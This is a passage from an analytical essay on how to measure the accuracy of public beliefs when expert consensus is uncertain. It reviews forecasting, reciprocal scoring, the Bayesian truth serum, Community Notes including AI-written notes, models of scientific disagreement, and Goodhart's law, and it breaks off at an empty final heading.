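The public becomes more accurate throughout, but the score falls by 25 points as people learn the truth. It then halves when the experts correct themselves, although hardly anyone has changed their mind that year. Someone who was right in 1984 is counted as misinformed for a decade, while someone who waited for the experts loses no marks until the answer key changes.

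Researchers can correct much of this by keeping people's original answers and marking them again whenever expert opinion changes, much as statistical offices revise old economic growth figures. They should also report recent or disputed questions separately, and leave out any where the supposed consensus is only an official statement. They could also mark answers against the experts' own credences, so that a person who doubts a claim loses fewer marks if experts are 70% sure of it than if they are 99% sure.

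None of this identifies people who are right before the experts are. Re-marking the answers would have credited people who suspected airborne spread in March 2020, but only after the advice had changed.

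## Scoring beliefs without an agreed answer key

People who are right before the experts can get credit if they make a forecast. A doctor who suspected in 1984 that bacteria cause ulcers could have predicted that ulcers would return less often in patients who took antibiotics than in those who took only antacids. A trial could then have shown whether she was right, whatever her colleagues thought.

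### Forecasts that later resolve

A forecasting survey collects people's credences in claims about the future and grades them with a proper score once the outcomes are known. It needs a rule, fixed in advance, for deciding what happened. "The river will flood this winter" is too vague, because neighbours may disagree about whether a wet car park counts as a flood. "The gauge at the bridge will read above four metres before 1 March" is much better, because respondents only have to trust the gauge and whoever reads it.

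Grading a person fairly takes many questions, because someone who gave the flood a credence of 0.2 may have been perfectly calibrated even if the river flooded. Many important beliefs also can't be checked against an outcome, or can't be checked soon enough. Nobody can observe how many people would have died under a policy that the government didn't adopt, and a forecast about the next century will resolve too late to be useful. Prediction markets have the same limits.

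Forecasting tournaments also tend to avoid questions with obvious answers. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) screens out any question whose answer is almost certain. This makes sense for comparing skilled forecasters, but a survey of public beliefs needs some settled questions, because people can be badly wrong about those too.

### Reciprocal scoring

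Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose a way to reward careful forecasts on questions that never resolve. An organiser recruits forecasters with good records, splits them into two teams that can't communicate, and pays each person more the closer her forecast is to the other team's median. If she thinks the other team is skilled and hard-working, she should expect its median to be near the truth, so her best guess about the median is her best guess about the truth.

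The method can fail if forecasters expect each other to be lazy. Suppose Anna, Bob and Charlie win a prize only if they give the same estimate of how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling. If they all expect the same number, nobody gains by giving a different one. Karger and colleagues show that only the careful answer can win if everyone knows that one of the three always does the careful modelling, and if they all expect such modelling to lead to the same number.

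A forecaster also has a reason to ignore evidence that the other team won't find. Large teams reduce this problem. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.5%. But whoever finds it has to convince her teammates, because one person's forecast barely moves a median.

Karger and colleagues tested the incentive on 1,284 people recruited online, who forecast ten quantities, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases, for a date less than four weeks away. The researchers offered one group prizes for accuracy and another group prizes for matching a panel of "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in an earlier tournament. In a control group, prizes went to people chosen at random.

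| Prizes for | Median error, main measure | Median error, full range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Matching the panel | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Nothing (random draw) | −0.34 | −0.32 |

Errors are in standard deviations from the control group's mean, and lower is better. Both incentives clearly helped. The second measure, which also graded how well people judged their own uncertainty, was the only one on which paying for accuracy did significantly better than paying for a match. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review, points out that this experiment was closer to scoring against a stand-in for the truth than to reciprocal scoring. The participants were predicting the answers of a panel of experts who were not predicting theirs, so the experiment couldn't show whether two teams would settle on a lazy answer.

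A second study used two teams, each with about a dozen excellent forecasters. In August 2020 they predicted American deaths from COVID-19 with and without each of 13 policies. The teams ranked the policies similarly by lives saved, with a correlation of 0.83, and Karger and colleagues take this agreement as evidence that the method gives stable results.

But the forecasters also shared a large error. Their median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, while the true figure was just under 379,000. Their median for 2021 was about 110,000, but nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of that September. If the other team's median for 2020 was also near 280,000, a forecaster who correctly predicted 379,000 would have lost money. The mathematical argument for reciprocal scoring assumes that each person's information is correct on average, which rules out this kind of error.

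### The surprisingly popular answer

Dražen Prelec of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has looked for ways to reward a minority that knows better. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) describes a method that chooses the answer that is more popular than people predicted. In one example, people say whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and predict what percentage of other people will say yes. Most say yes, because Philadelphia is a large and famous city in the state, but the capital is Harrisburg. People who know this expect to be outnumbered, whereas people who say yes expect nearly everyone to agree with them. "Yes" therefore gets fewer votes than predicted and "no" gets more, so the method chooses "no".

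Prelec and colleagues compare this with the question of whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which the majority gets right. The table uses their simplified model of the two questions, not survey results.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| People who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Their credence in yes | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Credence in no among people who say no | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Average prediction of yes votes | 81% | 42% |
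| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

The votes and credences are the same for both questions, so no method that used only them could get both answers right. The predictions differ because people know roughly how others would vote in each possible situation. In the model, 95% would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 67% would say yes if it weren't. People don't know which situation they are in, so they predict something in between, and the average prediction must be higher than the actual 67%. For Columbia, 67% would say yes if it were the capital and 17% if it weren't, so the average prediction must be lower than the actual 67%.

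Prelec had used the same comparison in 2004 to reward individuals, in a method he called the Bayesian truth serum. Each answer earns

answer score = ln(share of people who give the answer / share predicted to give it)

where the predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. People also earn points for predicting the shares accurately. In the Philadelphia example, "no" scores about 0.6 and "yes" about −0.2. Someone who thinks yes is 67% likely doesn't know this, and expects about 0.01 for saying yes and −0.55 for saying no, so she should still answer honestly. This assumes that other people answer honestly too, and that everyone has the same understanding of how evidence leads to votes.

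Prelec and colleagues tested the surprisingly popular rule on 490 items, including state capitals, trivia, photographs of skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote and, on the 290 items for which they also measured confidence, 24.2% fewer than a confidence-weighted vote. Compared with a majority vote, it reduced errors by 48% for state capitals but only 14% for trivia. The state capital questions were unusually favourable to the rule because each asked about a state's largest city, and people who assume that the largest city is the capital will often make the same mistake.

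The rule can correct a majority only if some people have better evidence and the others underestimate how many such people there are. If everyone in Northtown blames acid for ulcers and expects everyone else to blame it too, the actual and predicted shares are both 100%, and nothing in the answers reveals the mistake.

The rule can also favour a mistaken minority. Suppose that in 1984, 5% of doctors blamed bacteria for ulcers and their colleagues expected only 2% to. The bacterial explanation would have been surprisingly popular, and correct. But if the same percentages had later applied to Duesberg's view that HIV does not cause AIDS, that view would have been surprisingly popular too. In the model, people underestimate a minority only because they lack its evidence, but real people may underestimate it because its members keep quiet or mostly talk to each other.

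### Panels of ordinary readers

Another approach is to replace expensive experts with a politically balanced group of ordinary people. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) tested this on 207 articles that Facebook's software had selected for checking. In the study, 1,128 Americans each rated the accuracy of 20 articles from the headline and opening sentence, and the researchers averaged the ratings of equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. Three professional fact-checkers researched every article.

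The professional fact-checkers often disagreed. All three chose the same category (true, misleading, false or can't tell) for only 49.3% of articles, and each chose a different one for 8.7%. Their accuracy ratings had an average correlation of 0.62, and 0.56 for political articles. So a survey that used one fact-checker's verdicts as its answer key would mark some people wrong for agreeing with another fact-checker.

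The average rating of 22 laypeople who could see the publisher's name had a correlation of 0.66 with the average rating of the three fact-checkers. A fourth fact-checker who agreed with the other three as well as they agreed with each other would have a correlation of about 0.72 with that average, so the laypeople did slightly worse than a professional would have, though they did no research. Allen and colleagues note that 0.66 is higher than the correlation of 0.62 between individual fact-checkers, but that comparison favours the laypeople because an average of three ratings is more stable than one person's rating and so easier to match.

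Panels were better at separating true articles from the rest when the fact-checkers were unanimous. Given one true article and one other, a large panel would rate the true one higher at least 90% of the time if the fact-checkers had agreed about both, but less than 80% of the time if they hadn't. Panels therefore seem most useful for checking many fairly clear claims cheaply. They are likely to miss a falsehood that sounds plausible to both parties, and comparing them with fact-checkers won't reveal the mistake if the fact-checkers believe the falsehood too.

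### Community Notes

Community Notes, a programme on the social network X, gives ordinary users a larger role. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", which count as 1, 0.5 and 0. An algorithm then uses the ratings to decide which notes everyone sees. It models each rating as

rating = overall mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

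The rater intercept measures how generous a rater usually is. The rater factor is her position on the main line of disagreement among raters, which the algorithm infers from their ratings and which closely matches the political divide between left and right. The note factor measures how much a note appeals to one end of that line. The note intercept is the approval that the other terms don't explain, and X displays a note only if its intercept is high enough.

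Suppose the overall mean is 0.5, all raters are equally generous, and 90% of them are on the right. Raters on the left have a factor of −0.8, and those on the right have a factor of 0.8.

| | Note intercept | Note factor | Rating from the left | Rating from the right | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 0.3 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Note B | 0 | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

Note B has the higher average rating, but only because most raters share its viewpoint. Note A has the higher intercept, because both sides approve of it. Meta's *Community Notes* similarly publishes a note only when people who have disagreed in the past agree that it is helpful.

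A high intercept means that people with different viewpoints approve of a note, but the note can still be false. In 1975, people on both the left and the right would probably have approved of a note that blamed acid for ulcers. A correct note saying that the 2020 election wasn't stolen could have a low intercept, since many Republicans sincerely believe that it was. When people reject a note, the algorithm can't determine whether the note is wrong or the people rating it are.

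Medical professionals judged 97% of 205 notes that X displayed about COVID-19 to be accurate, according to *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025). The paper adds that notes often rely on professional fact-checkers, so part of this accuracy may come from the experts whom the volunteers cite. Political disputes have fewer sources that both sides trust, so it would be risky to assume that notes about them are as accurate.

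Most notes never reach the public. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by the programme's own staff, reports that only 10.4% of human-written notes become "helpful" and 9.0% "not helpful", even excluding undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings. The rest stay undecided and hidden. Ten ratings is in effect the minimum for display, partly because the algorithm pulls each note's intercept towards zero until the note has enough ratings to outweigh the pull. An accurate note on an obscure post may therefore never get enough ratings to appear.

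Notes can also appear too late to help people who have already read the post and moved on. According to a public comment to the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's decisions about content, notes on X appeared too slowly, and in November 2025 X began testing a new way of scoring them.

X has also tried to increase the supply of notes by letting AI systems write them, though people still rate them. Miller and colleagues report that this has raised the number of notes displayed each day by 86% since September 2025. In June 2026 the company's own AI writer produced 52% of all displayed notes. Among posts with a displayed note, 42% had notes only from AI, and the company's staff infer that people would not have covered these posts. This may overstate the AI's contribution, because some volunteers may have skipped posts that already had a note. When the company's AI writer and others both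 proposed notes on a post, the AI writer was first 60% of the time.

*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) provides the best independent evidence on AI-written notes. Over three months, the researchers' own AI system published 1,614 notes on X. They compared these with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using more than 108,000 ratings. On a scale from 0 to 1, AI notes scored about 0.10 higher than human notes among neutral and left-leaning raters, but only about 0.01 higher among right-leaning raters.

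Even so, 13% of the AI notes reached "helpful" status, compared with 18% of the human ones. The AI notes usually arrived later and received fewer ratings, so this difference may be a poor measure of their quality. When Li and Bakker counted only raters who had judged every note on a post, the AI notes had slightly higher helpfulness scores. These results show which notes people prefer, and people may prefer a well-written note without noticing a mistake in it. If one AI system writes half of all displayed notes, its mistakes could recur across thousands of posts.

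X's collaborative notes, which AI drafts and revises in response to feedback, have a further weakness as an answer key. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) explains that a note's status locks after two weeks without a change. The evidence about a new disease may take much longer to settle.

### Ratings of truth instead of helpfulness

*Improving social media for democratic discourse*, an October 2026 white paper by Cheng, Farzmahdi and colleagues, proposes asking users directly how likely a post is to be true, on a scale from 0 to 1. The platform would show how the ratings were distributed and combine them into one probability. It could adjust for an unrepresentative mix of political views among raters and correct the ratings of users who are usually overconfident.

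This correction matters for some ways of combining the ratings, such as averaging log odds, ln(x/(1 − x)), which is one option in the proposal. This method gives confident people more influence than an ordinary average does. Without a correction or a cap, a single user who clicked 1 would have infinite log odds and outweigh everyone who had any doubt.

The correction requires a record of how often each user has been right, so the platform would still need an answer key for some posts. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether users' judgements depend on each other unless those users have rated many of the same posts. Correcting each user's overconfidence would not remove a mistake that many users picked up from the same story. The proposal is untested, but it would collect credences in factual claims, which Community Notes doesn't do.

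### Which methods catch a shared mistake

Imagine using each method in 1975, when nearly all doctors blamed acid for ulcers and a few suspected bacteria.

| Method | What stands in for the truth | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved forecasts | What later happens | People who predict that antibiotics will work gain after a trial |
| Reciprocal scoring | Another team's median | Blaming acid pays |
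| Bayesian truth serum | Votes compared with predictions | Blaming bacteria pays if people underestimate how many others do |
| Lay panels | The average of a balanced group | The claim about bacteria gets a low rating |
| Community Notes | Approval across viewpoints | A note blaming acid can appear |
| Probability ratings | Credences adjusted for past accuracy | Acid wins unless the doubters have much better records |

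Only resolved forecasts can detect an error that everyone shares, and only if the error leads people to expect the wrong outcome. The Bayesian truth serum and the surprisingly popular rule can detect an error when an informed minority remains, but they may also reward a misinformed minority. Reciprocal scoring directly rewards people for sharing a mistake. Lay panels and Community Notes can reward it too, if anyone uses their verdicts to grade beliefs. Political balance protects only against errors confined to one side.

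Mixing in questions that will resolve soon makes the other methods safer. The COVID-19 tournament did this almost by accident. Nobody could check how many lives a mask mandate would have saved, but the forecasts of total deaths resolved within months, and both teams turned out to have been too optimistic. That error gave policymakers a reason to doubt the teams' other numbers, which the teams' agreement with each other could not have done, but it didn't prove that their ranking of the policies was wrong.

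## What disagreement contributes to finding the truth

Scoring people on accuracy, even with a perfect answer key, would count against some who help others find the truth. In the 1790s the chemist Joseph Priestley was one of the few who still defended phlogiston, a substance that burning materials were supposed to release. He was wrong, and his accuracy score would correctly reflect that. But chemistry may have benefited from having someone keep testing a theory that nearly everyone else had dropped.

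### Mill's arguments as predictions

The British philosopher John Stuart Mill gave the classic defence of dissent in *On Liberty* (1859). If a silenced opinion is true, he argued, people lose the chance to correct an error. If it is false, they lose the clearer understanding of the truth that comes from its "collision with error". Mill didn't test his arguments, but researchers could check some of what they imply.

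| Mill's claim | What we should find if he is right |
|---|---|
| A silenced opinion may be true | Societies that punish dissent keep their errors for longer |
| People can rely on a belief only if others are free to refute it | Beliefs that have faced open criticism turn out false less often than protected ones |
| Rival opinions often each contain part of the truth | Disputes often end in a view that combines both sides |
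| People who never hear objections forget why their belief is true | People who have heard objections explain their belief better and resist bad arguments against it |

The long survival of Lysenko's theory of heredity in the Soviet Union fits the first prediction, though one case is weak evidence. In the early 1960s, the psychologist William McGuire tested part of the last prediction using beliefs that almost nobody questions, such as the belief that people should brush their teeth often. People who had read objections and replies to them held on to these beliefs better under a later attack than people who had read only supporting arguments.

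Disagreement can help people find the truth even when nobody believes anything false. Mill's example is the devil's advocate, whom the Catholic Church appointed to argue against making someone a saint, and who didn't have to believe his own case. But Mill also thought that people should hear objections from those who believe them, because they will argue hardest. If he was right about that, a society may need some people to have false beliefs.

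### Dividing the work

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) asks how many people should work on the less promising idea. He imagines that on the morning of 23 April 1787 the evidence makes phlogiston 51% likely and Antoine Lavoisier's new chemistry 49% likely. At noon Lavoisier does an experiment that reverses the figures. If chemists all follow the evidence, they work on phlogiston until they hear the result, and then they all abandon that theory. Kitcher thinks that anyone directing their research would have wanted people working on both theories all along.

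His mathematics is simplest for a choice between methods. Chemists want to know the structure of an important molecule, and at most one of two methods will reveal it. If n people use a method, its chance of success is

p × (1 − e⁻ᵏⁿ)

where p is the chance of success with unlimited staff and k is how quickly extra people help. With N people in total, the best number to assign to the more promising method is

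n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

Take 100 chemists, with p₁ = 0.5, p₂ = 0.3 and k = 0.05.

| On the better method | On the other method | Chance that someone succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 50% |
| 66 | 34 | 73% |
| 55 | 45 | 74% |

The middle row shows how the chemists divide if they care only about winning a prize. Each chemist's chance of winning is an equal share of her method's chance of success, so chemists leave the crowded method until nobody gains by switching. Their ambition brings them close to the best division. With only ten chemists, however, all ten should use the better method, because they are too few to reach the point where one of them would help more by using the other.

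Prize-seekers can also neglect a method that needs many people before it has a real chance of working, because nobody wants to be the first to try it. Kitcher suggests that laboratory directors can solve this by moving a whole team to the method at once, so some local autocracy may be good for science.

For theories, he compares putting everyone on the favourite with splitting them. Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities of the two theories, which add up to 1. If everyone works on one theory, the community gains u₁ if it is true and loses u₁ if it is false. If they split up and manage to settle the question, they gain a smaller amount, u₂. And p is the chance that a true theory overcomes its current problems once enough people work on it. Splitting is better when

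p × u₂ > (q₁ − q₂) × u₁

If p is 0.5 and u₂ is half of u₁, this holds as long as the favourite is less than 62.5% likely. So the formula supports a substantial division of effort on open questions but not on nearly settled ones. The loss from a few holdouts is much smaller than from an even split, and Kitcher welcomes them too. Alexander du Toit, for example, kept developing the theory of continental drift in the 1930s, when geophysicists thought they had shown that continents couldn't move.

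Even if all the chemists believe the better-supported theory, some of them might work on its rival. Kitcher thinks this makes little sense for a chemist who wants only to have true beliefs herself, since working on a false theory will probably give her more false beliefs. It makes sense if she cares about what the community will eventually know, or if she wants the prize.

### How sharing results can mislead everyone

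The philosopher Kevin Zollman, in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), studies scientists who always pursue the option they think is best. In one example, four medical researchers assign different probabilities to a new treatment being better than the old one, whose success rate they already know. The two who assign a probability above 0.5 try the new treatment. It is better, but each gets disappointing results that have a 40% chance of occurring if the treatment is better and a 60% chance if it is worse.

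| Researcher | Credence before | After all results are shared | If nobody shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| D | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.56 |

When the researchers share their results, all four end up below 0.5. They stop using the new treatment, so they get no more evidence about it and never discover their mistake. None of them has reasoned badly, and two such results will occur 16% of the time. If D hadn't seen C's result, she would have kept testing and might have corrected the error.

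Zollman turned this into a simulation, building on work by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. The old treatment works 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%, but the simulated scientists know only that the new one's rate is either 50.1% or 49.9%. Each scientist starts with a random level of confidence that the new treatment is better. In each round, those who favour the new treatment test it, and everyone updates by Bayes' rule on their own results and their neighbours'. A run ends when everyone has given up on the new treatment or everyone is more than 99.99% sure that it is better.

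He ran each network 10,000 times. Scientists in a ring, who each saw only two neighbours' results, settled on the better treatment more often than scientists who saw everyone's results, but took much longer. Among all possible networks of six people, the success rate ranged from roughly 80% to 90%, and the average time to reach the truth ranged from a few hundred rounds to more than a thousand. Four of the five most reliable networks had so few links that removing any one would have split the group. In the five fastest, all or nearly all pairs of people were linked.

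Dense networks fail because everyone sees the same unlucky results at once. After disappointing results, about four times as many people changed treatment in a dense network as in a sparse one. When only one person was still testing the new treatment, a dense network was nearly three times as likely as a sparse one to have nobody testing it in the next round.

In 2010 Zollman published a version of the model in which scientists consider many possible success rates and hold their opinions with different strengths. The ring again beat the complete network, unless the scientists began with very firm opinions. Then the complete network did best, because stubborn scientists kept testing both options and eventually saw all the evidence. In sparse networks, stubborn scientists often failed to agree even after 10,000 rounds. Zollman concluded that a community needs transient diversity, or disagreement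 that lasts long enough for scientists to test the alternatives and then ends.

Eddy Palmer's failure to find stomach bacteria in 1954 was the kind of result Zollman had in mind. It was an honest mistake, probably due to a stain that shows these bacteria poorly, and it persuaded nearly everyone. The Greek doctor John Lykoudis kept testing the alternative. From 1958 he treated ulcer patients with antibiotics, reportedly with great success. But the authorities fined him, and he couldn't get his results published, so his evidence couldn't correct the people it didn't reach.

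### Only on hard problems

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran the simulation under a wider range of conditions and found that the advantage of sparse networks, which it calls the Zollman effect, is confined to hard problems. With ten scientists running 1,000 trials each per round, the advantage fell below two percentage points when the new treatment worked 51% of the time, and disappeared at 52.5%. The effect therefore doesn't show that scientists should generally talk less.

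The effect also shrinks in larger groups. These are their results for 100 scientists, with the new treatment back at 50.1%:

| | Everyone sees everything | Ring |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the truth | 99.12% | 100% |
| Average rounds needed | 20 | 1,977 |

Very few communities would wait a hundred times as long for a gain of less than one percentage point. The effect is stronger with smaller batches of data, because short runs of trials are more often misleading. Rosenstock and colleagues never saw the effect reverse, but they doubt that it is common in real science, because nobody knows which settings of such a simple model match real communities. They do mention an experiment by Winter Mason and colleagues in which less connected groups of people seemed to do better on harder searches. Pöyhönen's *Value of cognitive diversity in science* (2017) reached a similar conclusion with a different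 model, in which variety in how scientists search helped only on problems that were difficult enough.

Rosenstock and colleagues suggest better remedies for a shortage of good data than hiding the data that exists. Scientists can require more evidence before they drop a theory, or spend some of their time on options they think are worse. In simulations by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman, scientists who often tried the option they thought inferior did better in dense networks than in sparse ones. This suggests that a community should share its evidence widely and make sure that somebody keeps exploring. In *How should we promote transient diversity in science?*, Wu and O'Connor (2023) see a role for funding bodies, which can coordinate who works on what without keeping anyone ignorant or making anyone dogmatic.

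### Do varied groups beat the best individuals?

Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, study people who differ in how they look for answers, whereas Zollman's scientists disagree about what is true. In the simulation, 2,000 positions form a circle, each with a random value, and the task is to find the highest. Each problem solver has three step sizes between 1 and 20. One with the steps 12, 4 and 13 looks 12 places ahead and moves there if the value is higher, then tries 4, then 13, and continues until none of her steps leads to a higher value. In a team, when one person gets stuck, another takes over from that position.

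Hong and Page simulated 6,840 possible problem solvers and found that ten chosen at random did better as a team than the ten who did best alone. They also published a theorem that was supposed to explain why, and Page later wrote that the claim was as true as 1 + 1 = 2.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson (2014), in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, replied that the theorem is false as stated and trivial once corrected. It assumes that no problem solver can always find the answer alone, but that all the different ones together always can. It then compares a random team large enough to include every distinct problem solver with a team of copies of the best one. Copies get stuck in the same places, so they do no better than one person. With six distinct problem solvers, for example, the theorem might compare fifty random picks from the six with the best fifty out of 10,000 random picks. No employer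 chooses staff this way, although Page presented the theorem as advice on hiring.

Thompson also tested whether diversity explained the simulation's results. Hong and Page had compared the three steps of each pair of problem solvers position by position, and scored the pair as more diverse the more steps differed. Teams that Thompson built to have the highest possible diversity score did worse than a typical random team. She concluded that the simulation illustrates the well-known benefits of randomness in computing, not the benefits of diversity.

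Thompson is right about the theorem, but her test may only show that Hong and Page measured diversity badly. By their measure, someone with the steps 10, 6 and 17 is as different as possible from someone with 17, 10 and 6. But both get stuck at exactly the same positions, because they use the same three steps. In the run that Thompson prints, three of the ten best performers had these steps in some order. Together, the ten best had only 10 of the 20 step sizes, while the random team she lists had 19. So the random team had many more ways to get unstuck, which is a kind of diversity even if Hong and Page's measure doesn't capture it.

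The random values are a more serious limitation. Someone who does well on one circle has no particular advantage on the next, so "ability" in this simulation has little to do with expertise. On smoother landscapes, where nearby positions have similar values, a team of the best individuals can outperform a diverse one. Giving everyone a wider choice of steps can restore the advantage of diversity. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, replicated the models and concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that we can't reliably determine when from these models.

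### When disagreement does harm

In all of these models, people trust each other's evidence. Cailin O'Connor and James Weatherall dropped this assumption in *Scientific Polarization* (2018). The scientists in their model choose between two treatments, as Zollman's do, but discount results from colleagues whose credences are far from their own. The discount is the gap between the two credences multiplied by a level of mistrust, m. When the discount reaches 1, they ignore the result completely.

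Suppose a doctor has a credence of 0.3 that a new treatment is better, and a colleague with a credence of 0.95 reports a good result. The result is 60% likely if the treatment is better and 40% likely if it is worse. With no mistrust, the doctor's credence rises to 0.39. If the mistrust parameter m is 1, it rises to 0.33, and if m is 2, it doesn't move. The people testing the treatment become more certain, so the gap widens and the doubters stop listening to the only colleagues with new evidence. The community can split permanently even though everyone reports honestly and wants the truth. More mistrust also left fewer people with the right belief on average.

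*Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (2018) extends this to several unrelated questions. People who disagree about one question start to discount each other's evidence on the rest, so they form factions whose members agree about all of them. Conformity can also cause a lasting split. In *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018), scientists trust the evidence but like to do what their neighbours do, so two close-knit groups with a single link between them can settle on different treatments.

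Some disagreement is created deliberately. In 1969 an executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote that "doubt is our product". *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) models this by adding two kinds of participant to a model of scientists: policymakers, who learn from the scientists but do no research, and a propagandist, who sends the policymakers evidence. The propagandist can lead policymakers to settle on the false view, while the scientists settle on the true one, just by passing on genuine studies that happened to support the false view.

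A company can mislead policymakers more easily by publicising only the studies that suit it when those studies are small. Say a new treatment cures 60% of patients and the old one 50%, and scientists test the new one on 1,000 people. If they run 100 studies of ten patients, about 17 will find that fewer than half recovered, and a company could publicise all 17. If they run ten studies of 100 patients, there is only about a 16% chance that even one will find this. A policymaker who saw every study would reach the right answer either way. Rosenstock and colleagues cite work by Bennett Holman and Bruner in which denser networks cope better with biased researchers, the opposite of Zollman's result for honest ones.

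Whether disagreement helps people find the truth depends on what they do with each other's evidence. Bringing opponents together isn't always enough. In *Social network structure and the achievement of consensus*, Zollman (2012) found in two further models that more contact can help people agree and find the truth, but doesn't always.

*The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds* (Feng Shi and colleagues, 2019) estimated Wikipedia editors' politics from how much they contributed to conservative or liberal articles. Articles with a balanced mix of committed editors from both sides were of higher quality than articles whose editors leaned the same way. The difference was clearest for political topics but also appeared for social issues and science. Mixed teams had longer arguments on the discussion pages and appealed to Wikipedia's policies more often.

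This was not an experiment, and editors who choose to work with opponents may be unusually patient. Quality was also judged by Wikipedia's own standards, such as coverage and sourcing, which aren't the same as accuracy. But the result makes sense given the polarisation models. Editors have to produce a shared text and support it with sources that their opponents can check, so they can't ignore the other side's evidence.

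### What a snapshot misses

A survey taken on one day counts dissenters' wrong beliefs as errors, even if their work will later improve everyone's beliefs. For example, suppose three communities of 100 people face the same 100 questions, and the better-supported answer is correct on 80 of them. In the uniform community, everyone believes the better-supported answer. In the dissenting community, ten people believe the rival answer to each question, and over the next decade their work corrects ten of the majority's 20 mistakes. In the exploring community, ten people investigate the rival answer to each question without believing it, and their work corrects the same number of mistakes.

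| | Uniform | Dissenting | Exploring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average individual accuracy today | 80% | 74% | 80% |
| The same after ten years | 80% | 82% | 90% |
| Majority answers correct today | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| The same after ten years | 80% | 90% | 90% |

The dissenting community looks worst when judged by today's average. Scoring people repeatedly helps, but slowly. If the corrections arrive at a steady rate and nothing changes afterwards, the dissenting community's average over the whole period takes 20 years to catch up with the uniform community's. If the dissenters had corrected only five mistakes, their community's average would never catch up. It would stay at 78% because ten people would still reject each correct answer, even though the majority would be right more often than in the uniform community.

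Scoring the pooled judgement removes the penalty for dissent, since ten dissenters can't change a majority vote. But it hides harmful disagreement. A town where 60% know a vaccine is safe and 40% are certain it is dangerous would get full marks on that question.

Another option is to report the amount of disagreement separately, for example as the variance of people's credences. That number would be the same whether the disagreement came from rival research programmes or from a tobacco company's publicity. Researchers could learn more by following the same people over time to see whether both sides move when new evidence arrives. Productive disagreement should shrink as results come in, while mistrustful factions should stay apart. The study would have to run long enough to tell the two apart, since the ring of 100 scientists that Rosenstock and colleagues simulated took nearly 2,000 rounds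 on average to agree and could have looked permanently divided for much of that time.

I would keep average individual accuracy as the main measure for the general public, most of whom aren't investigating anything, and report it over many years. For researchers and other investigators, a better measure is their pooled judgement, together with a record of which alternatives someone is still testing. The exploring community does best on every line of the table, so a society should try to separate what people investigate from what they believe. It may not fully succeed. Du Toit and Lykoudis worked for years against their colleagues' opinion, and people who thought their own ideas were probably wrong might have given up sooner.

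## What happens when measured public accuracy becomes a target

Suppose a government funded schools, broadcasters and health agencies according to how accurate the public's beliefs were. These organisations would have a reason to raise the score in the easiest way, and it is usually easier to teach people the answers to a survey than to make them better informed. The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, in a discussion of attempts to control the money supply, that a statistical relationship tends to break down once officials use it to control something. This is now called Goodhart's law, and its popular form is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

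The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar law at about the same time by studying how governments evaluate social programmes. He argued that the more officials rely on a number to make decisions, the more people will corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity they wanted to monitor. A school that drills pupils for a survey of public knowledge makes the survey less informative and takes up time the pupils could have spent learning something else.

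### Four ways for a measure to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen. The simplest, called regressional, occurs because choosing the option with the best score partly selects for luck. Suppose a ministry tries twenty information campaigns, whose real effects on public accuracy average zero and have a standard deviation of 1 point. If its surveys measure each effect with a standard error of 1.5 points, the best-scoring campaign will typically show a gain of about 3.4 points, but its real effect will be about 1 point.

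An extremal failure occurs when a relationship that holds for ordinary scores does not hold for extreme ones. Among people with ordinary scores, those who reject more false claims may well be better informed. But the people who reject the most false claims are those who reject every claim, so they are wrong about all the true ones.

In a causal failure, someone raises the measure without affecting what it used to indicate. Short political quizzes are vulnerable to this. For example, people who can name the health minister probably know more about vaccines, because they learn about both by following the news. If the ministry put the minister's name on every bus, more people would know the name, but they would know no more about vaccines.

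In an adversarial failure, someone with a different goal exploits the measure. For example, a broadcaster that earned a bonus for having a well-informed audience could get hold of the survey questions and read out the answers the evening before the survey.

Only adversarial failures involve someone trying to beat the measure, so a ministry of honest people could still mislead itself. The different kinds of failure also need different remedies. Surveying more people would make the comparison between campaigns more reliable, but it wouldn't help if the broadcaster had the survey questions.

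### What happened to school tests

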